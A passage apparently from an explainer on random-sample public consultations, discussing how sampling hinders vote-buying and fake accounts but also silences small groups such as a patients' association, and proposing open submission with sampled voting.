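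A random sample makes buying votes much harder, since the attacker doesn't know in advance whom to pay. X relies on the same uncertainty when it solicits ratings from contributors. The protection ends if participants discuss their selection online or someone leaks the list of names, because an attacker can then approach 1,050 people directly instead of recruiting tens of thousands.

Sampling stops sincere organizing just as effectively. In an open consultation, the patients' association could persuade fifty members to vote. If patients with the same illness make up 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, whatever the association did. A group needs 14 people in the sample to guarantee a place on a slate of 75, so ten are too few. This is the right result if the organizers want to measure public opinion, but it leaves a small group with no way to show that it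 cares more than others do.

Organizers can give such groups a way to take part by letting anyone submit statements but only a random sample vote on them. The association could then present its proposals on medical advice to the sample, along with its reasons. Fifty extra accounts would no longer bring fifty extra votes, but attackers could still flood the list with duplicate or vaguely worded statements, so moderators would have as much work as before.
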